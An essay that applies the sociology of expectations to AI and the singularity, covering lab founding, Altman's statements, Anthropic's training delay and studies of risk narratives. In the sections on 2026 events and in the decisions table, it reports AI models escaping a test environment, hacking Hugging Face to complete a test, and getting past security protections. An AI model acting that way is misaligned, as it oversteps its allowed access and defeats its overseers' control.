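The sociology of expectations studies what promises about technology do before anyone has kept them. In the 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how such promises turn into obligations. Applied to a race between companies, the process goes like this:

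1. Someone promises that a technology will do something important, which attracts money and talented people.
2. Rivals can't be sure the promise is false, so they start similar projects.
3. The promise becomes a requirement. Funders ask why a project is behind, and engineers treat the target as part of their job.
4. All this work makes part of the promise come true, and the next promise is easier to believe.

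The second step can happen without anyone becoming more convinced. Suppose a system would cost a company $10 billion to build and would earn it $50 billion if the promise came true. The project is worth funding if the chance of success is above 20%. Now suppose a rival is building one too, and its success would destroy the company's existing $50 billion business unless the company had its own system. The project is now worth funding if the chance is above 10%. An executive who puts the chance at 15% would fund the project only if there were a rival.

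Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast shaping what people expect and do. Gordon Moore observed a trend in 1965, and chip companies later wrote its continuation into joint plans, with a date for each improvement. Companies expected to lose customers to competitors if they missed a date. Kurzweil's curve of computing prices therefore partly reflects engineers' efforts to keep the trend going.

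Expectations can provide chips and researchers for a project, but they can't guarantee that its methods will work. Unlike a bank, which needs its customers' confidence to stay open, a computer program doesn't run any better because people believe in it. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, and the United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own. Money, rivals and a sense of obligation all appeared, yet the Japanese project missed its main goals because its methods didn't work well enough.

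### The visions behind the rules

Governments also act on visions of technology. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics, calls such a vision a sociotechnical imaginary. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev quote her definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible. People share an imaginary, institutions adopt it, and officials repeat it in public.

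Oldenburg and Papyshev describe an earlier study that compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study argued that such strategies lock governments in, because they then need returns on their investments and have to keep their promises. Van Lente describes much the same process.

In a study presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Oldenburg and Papyshev closely read one manifesto from each of three camps. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represented people who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represented accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics who focus on present harms. They compared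 the texts' social values, views of science, visions of the future and views on how much people can still change it.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected or hoped-for future | Superintelligence destroys humanity | Technology brings ever greater abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can also refuse it |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities and grassroots groups |
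| What happens if they don't | Extinction | Stagnation | Existing inequalities get worse |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends. This is a rather weak kind of determinism. A doctor who says a wound will become infected unless somebody cleans it is not a fatalist, and MIRI's call for an international halt makes sense only if people can stop AI. The stronger finding is that each camp leaves little room for remedies other than its own.

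Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in law. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and an American executive order of 2023 placed special duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how the ideas reached policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or something else. The ideas may not have been needed, since European officials already regulated machinery and medical devices by category.

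Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments record what AI systems do, try out rules in small pilots, and compensate people who are harmed. They acknowledge the objection that a catastrophe might leave nobody a second chance, and answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. This is true, but people who fear a superintelligence worry about the first failure that goes unnoticed or can't be corrected.

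### Warnings that helped to start companies

The founders of DeepMind met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In a May 2015 email that later came out in court, Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021 former OpenAI staff who wanted a more cautious company founded Anthropic.

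This is van Lente's second step, driven by fear as well as ambition. Each founder could believe the technology was dangerous and still conclude that the world needed another company building it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had probably done more than anyone else to speed up its arrival, partly by getting people like Altman interested.

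The belief that nobody can stop AI also appears in official statements. In 2023 OpenAI said it was building superintelligence because it expected this to lead to a much better world than people could imagine. It also thought that trying to prevent superintelligence would be difficult and risky because so many others were working on it, although by then OpenAI was one of the main reasons they were.

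But the founders had also seen machines do new things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he joined the field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would become the best way to speed up medical research (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The idea of an intelligence explosion attracted little money for almost fifty years after Good's paper. Investors became interested after neural networks started winning image-recognition contests in 2012.

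### In the singularity, then on its eve

Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he had waited for it all his life and expected it to be hugely positive. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get material that might help them complete the test.

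In an interview released on December 6, Altman placed the singularity in the future again. He said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. He thought the next models might invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps even space elevators or nanobots. He said the order of the inventions was unpredictable but the trend seemed certain.

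The singularity has no agreed threshold, as Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, so Altman could say both things without contradicting any measurement. A company that said in July that it had repaid a loan, and in December that it was about to repay it, would be contradicting itself.

His advice changed more clearly than his predicted date. In July he called some rival companies' visions of the future terrifying and promised to push against them. In December he described himself as a natural accelerationist who had regretfully concluded that the world needs common limits on how fast AI improves itself. Sanders quotes him as saying he is not very confident that "nothing goes wrong for people" under full recursive self-improvement. The podcast belongs to the investment firm co-founded by Andreessen, who wrote the accelerationist manifesto.

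Business magazines now treat the singularity as news. *Fortune* called a package of articles "Welcome to the Singularity", and one of them, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (Fortune, 2026), collects six people's views. Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman run AI companies or divisions, Henry Shevlin is a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Kurzweil advises a company that works on brain-computer links. Only the philosopher Susan Schneider appears without a company affiliation. The six disagree sharply, and Schneider warns that people who enhance their brains too much may unknowingly end their own lives. But the questions are about whether AI can be good, whether people should merge with it, and whether it will become conscious, and not about who should decide what companies build.

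### Six weeks and fourteen days

Calls for restraint grew during 2026. According to Constantin, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and rival companies joined one such call in July, and in September Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards. Outlook Business reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted common safety standards. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may outpace people and wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than have humanity lose control over its future.

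Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His comment is harsh but fair for now, because the proposal leaves so much open.

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei presented the essay as a sequel to one in September that called for a slowdown.

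*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks and about 9% in 14 days. A customer choosing between two models might well notice a 30% difference. The difference matters much less to someone who fears a superintelligence, because Anthropic will reach the same capabilities slightly later.

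The AI Futures Project quantified that objection, estimating that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group supports the direction of Amodei's steps but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, the group wants an immediate pause and then an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

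Amodei also proposed principles for legislation, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists. They include outside evaluators with access like an employee's and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two largest rivals in AI were thus asking for limits on the process that Good thought would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion.

### What people feared and what machines did

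Some decisions made by believers in the singularity story would have made sense to people who had never heard of it, so the story does not explain everything they do.

| Decision | What AI had already done | What people expected |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Recognised images and played simple video games | AI at least as capable as people, perhaps built first by Google |
| Anthropic withholds its model Mythos, April 2026 | Shown that it could get past security protections | Attacks across the internet |
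| OpenAI pauses some training, September 2026 | Escaped from a closed training environment | More escapes |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | Nothing that prompted the delay | A next model that would need better safeguards |

Anyone who owned a model that could break into other people's computers would have a reason to withhold it, whatever they thought about superintelligence. Expectations mattered most in the first and last rows. In 2015 there was no product to sell, and in November 2026 Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Even then, he was extrapolating from models that worked, so he didn't base his decision on the singularity story alone.

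Two changes in American policy suggest that governments respond both to visions of AI and to what AI can do. In January 2025, a new administration revoked the 2023 executive order on AI and issued one about American leadership. AI was much the same just before and just after, so the change came from politics and a different vision of AI. In June 2026, the same administration asked companies to share their models with the government for evaluation before wider release, ABC News reports. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model two months earlier. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos caused the request, but a new capability is a more likely cause than a new story, since the administration was still talking about a race.

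### Who gains from the warning

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks talk of superintelligence is mainly a claim to authority. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), he called it "politics masked as predictions". He argues that executives make themselves indispensable by warning of a terrible machine and saying that only they are responsible enough to build it. They can then ask for huge investments and light regulation. Meanwhile, he argues, a machine that doesn't exist gets more attention than warehouse workers under algorithmic management and people under automated surveillance.

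O'Sullivan also describes how the belief that general AI is inevitable helps bring it about. Investors fund general AI because it seems near, researchers follow the funding, and governments hesitate to hold back their own companies. Other kinds of AI then lack people and money, which leaves fewer alternatives to the predicted future. His best example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the controlling non-profit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Although the board had formal authority over the company, the people with the money and the skills decided the outcome.

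That case shows that a stated mission can give way to commercial power, but it doesn't support O'Sullivan's conclusion that the mission was only ever about profit. People who make money by warning about a danger may still be right about it. O'Sullivan also attributes to von Neumann the idea that machines could improve their own design, which isn't in Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann.

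Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas criticise the story for a different reason. They worry that policy designed for one godlike mind prepares for something that may never exist, while a society of people and many AI agents needs its own rules and institutions. OpenAI's idea of limiting perplexity is a good example of such policy because it doesn't account for how many copies of a model are running. Still, a government can prepare for both possibilities, as it does for epidemics and wars.

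The best reply to O'Sullivan is that the warnings have also led to restraint. He calls Anthropic's emphasis on safety theatre, but it delays the company's main product, which is unusually expensive for theatre. In its published principles, OpenAI also anticipates periods when companies and governments must solve serious safety problems before going further. O'Sullivan could answer that the companies still choose when to stop and for how long, so even their restraint confirms their authority. Outside evaluators would reduce that authority a little if they had the access Amodei proposes, and much more if they could stop a training run.

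### What headlines about extinction do to readers

O'Sullivan's complaint that superintelligence distracts people from present harms is common. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim on 10,800 people.

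Three online experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, saying that AI might cause a catastrophe. Another group's headlines covered present problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third group's covered AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

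Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. These are the effects of the catastrophe headlines, compared with the control group:

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, uncertain |
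| Seriousness of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |

The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one result, the fall of 0.42 in how seriously people took present harms, suggested that the headlines distracted people from those harms, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, about three of 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests, and the labels in the table reflect that adjustment.

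People in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. It doesn't settle O'Sullivan's complaint, which is mostly about governments, funders and researchers. A funder who worries about two problems still can't spend the same million dollars on both. Participants also read only five headlines, and the control group had already lived with the same story for more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the experiment can't measure the effects of years of repetition.

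### A social break before the technical one

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the greatest disruption might come from people expecting the singularity. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), he criticises accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles. These accounts, in his view, portray feedback that only makes things worse and a public that hardly resists.

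Jedlička expects much more conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, protesters have held hunger strikes, and some opponents have tried to poison the data that developers train models on. Jedlička imagines that as AI spreads, a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, will face "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. People may also divide over AI companions, some becoming attached to them and others resenting being managed by a machine.

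A "social singularity", in Jedlička's sense, is a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting the technological singularity. They act as if the threshold were already near or inevitable, and their response becomes strong enough to redirect AI development. Protests or slow regulation alone don't count. If the response stops AI's progress, the forecast will have been self-defeating, unlike the one about Merton's bank, which failed because people expected it to. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings and the singularity might follow, or that a government might crush the opposition and strengthen the existing order.

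The events of 2026 don't meet this definition. A six-week delay and a proposal without a first threshold haven't redirected AI, although binding international limits might. Jedlička also doesn't say how strong a response has to be, so people could disagree about whether they are in a social singularity or only approaching one. His precedents are mixed too. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers, and the factories kept their machines.

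He may be right that nobody could predict the timing. He cites work on thresholds by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who in 1978 imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up rioting. If someone who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needed one, the first person riots alone and nobody joins, even though an opinion poll would find almost no difference between the two crowds.
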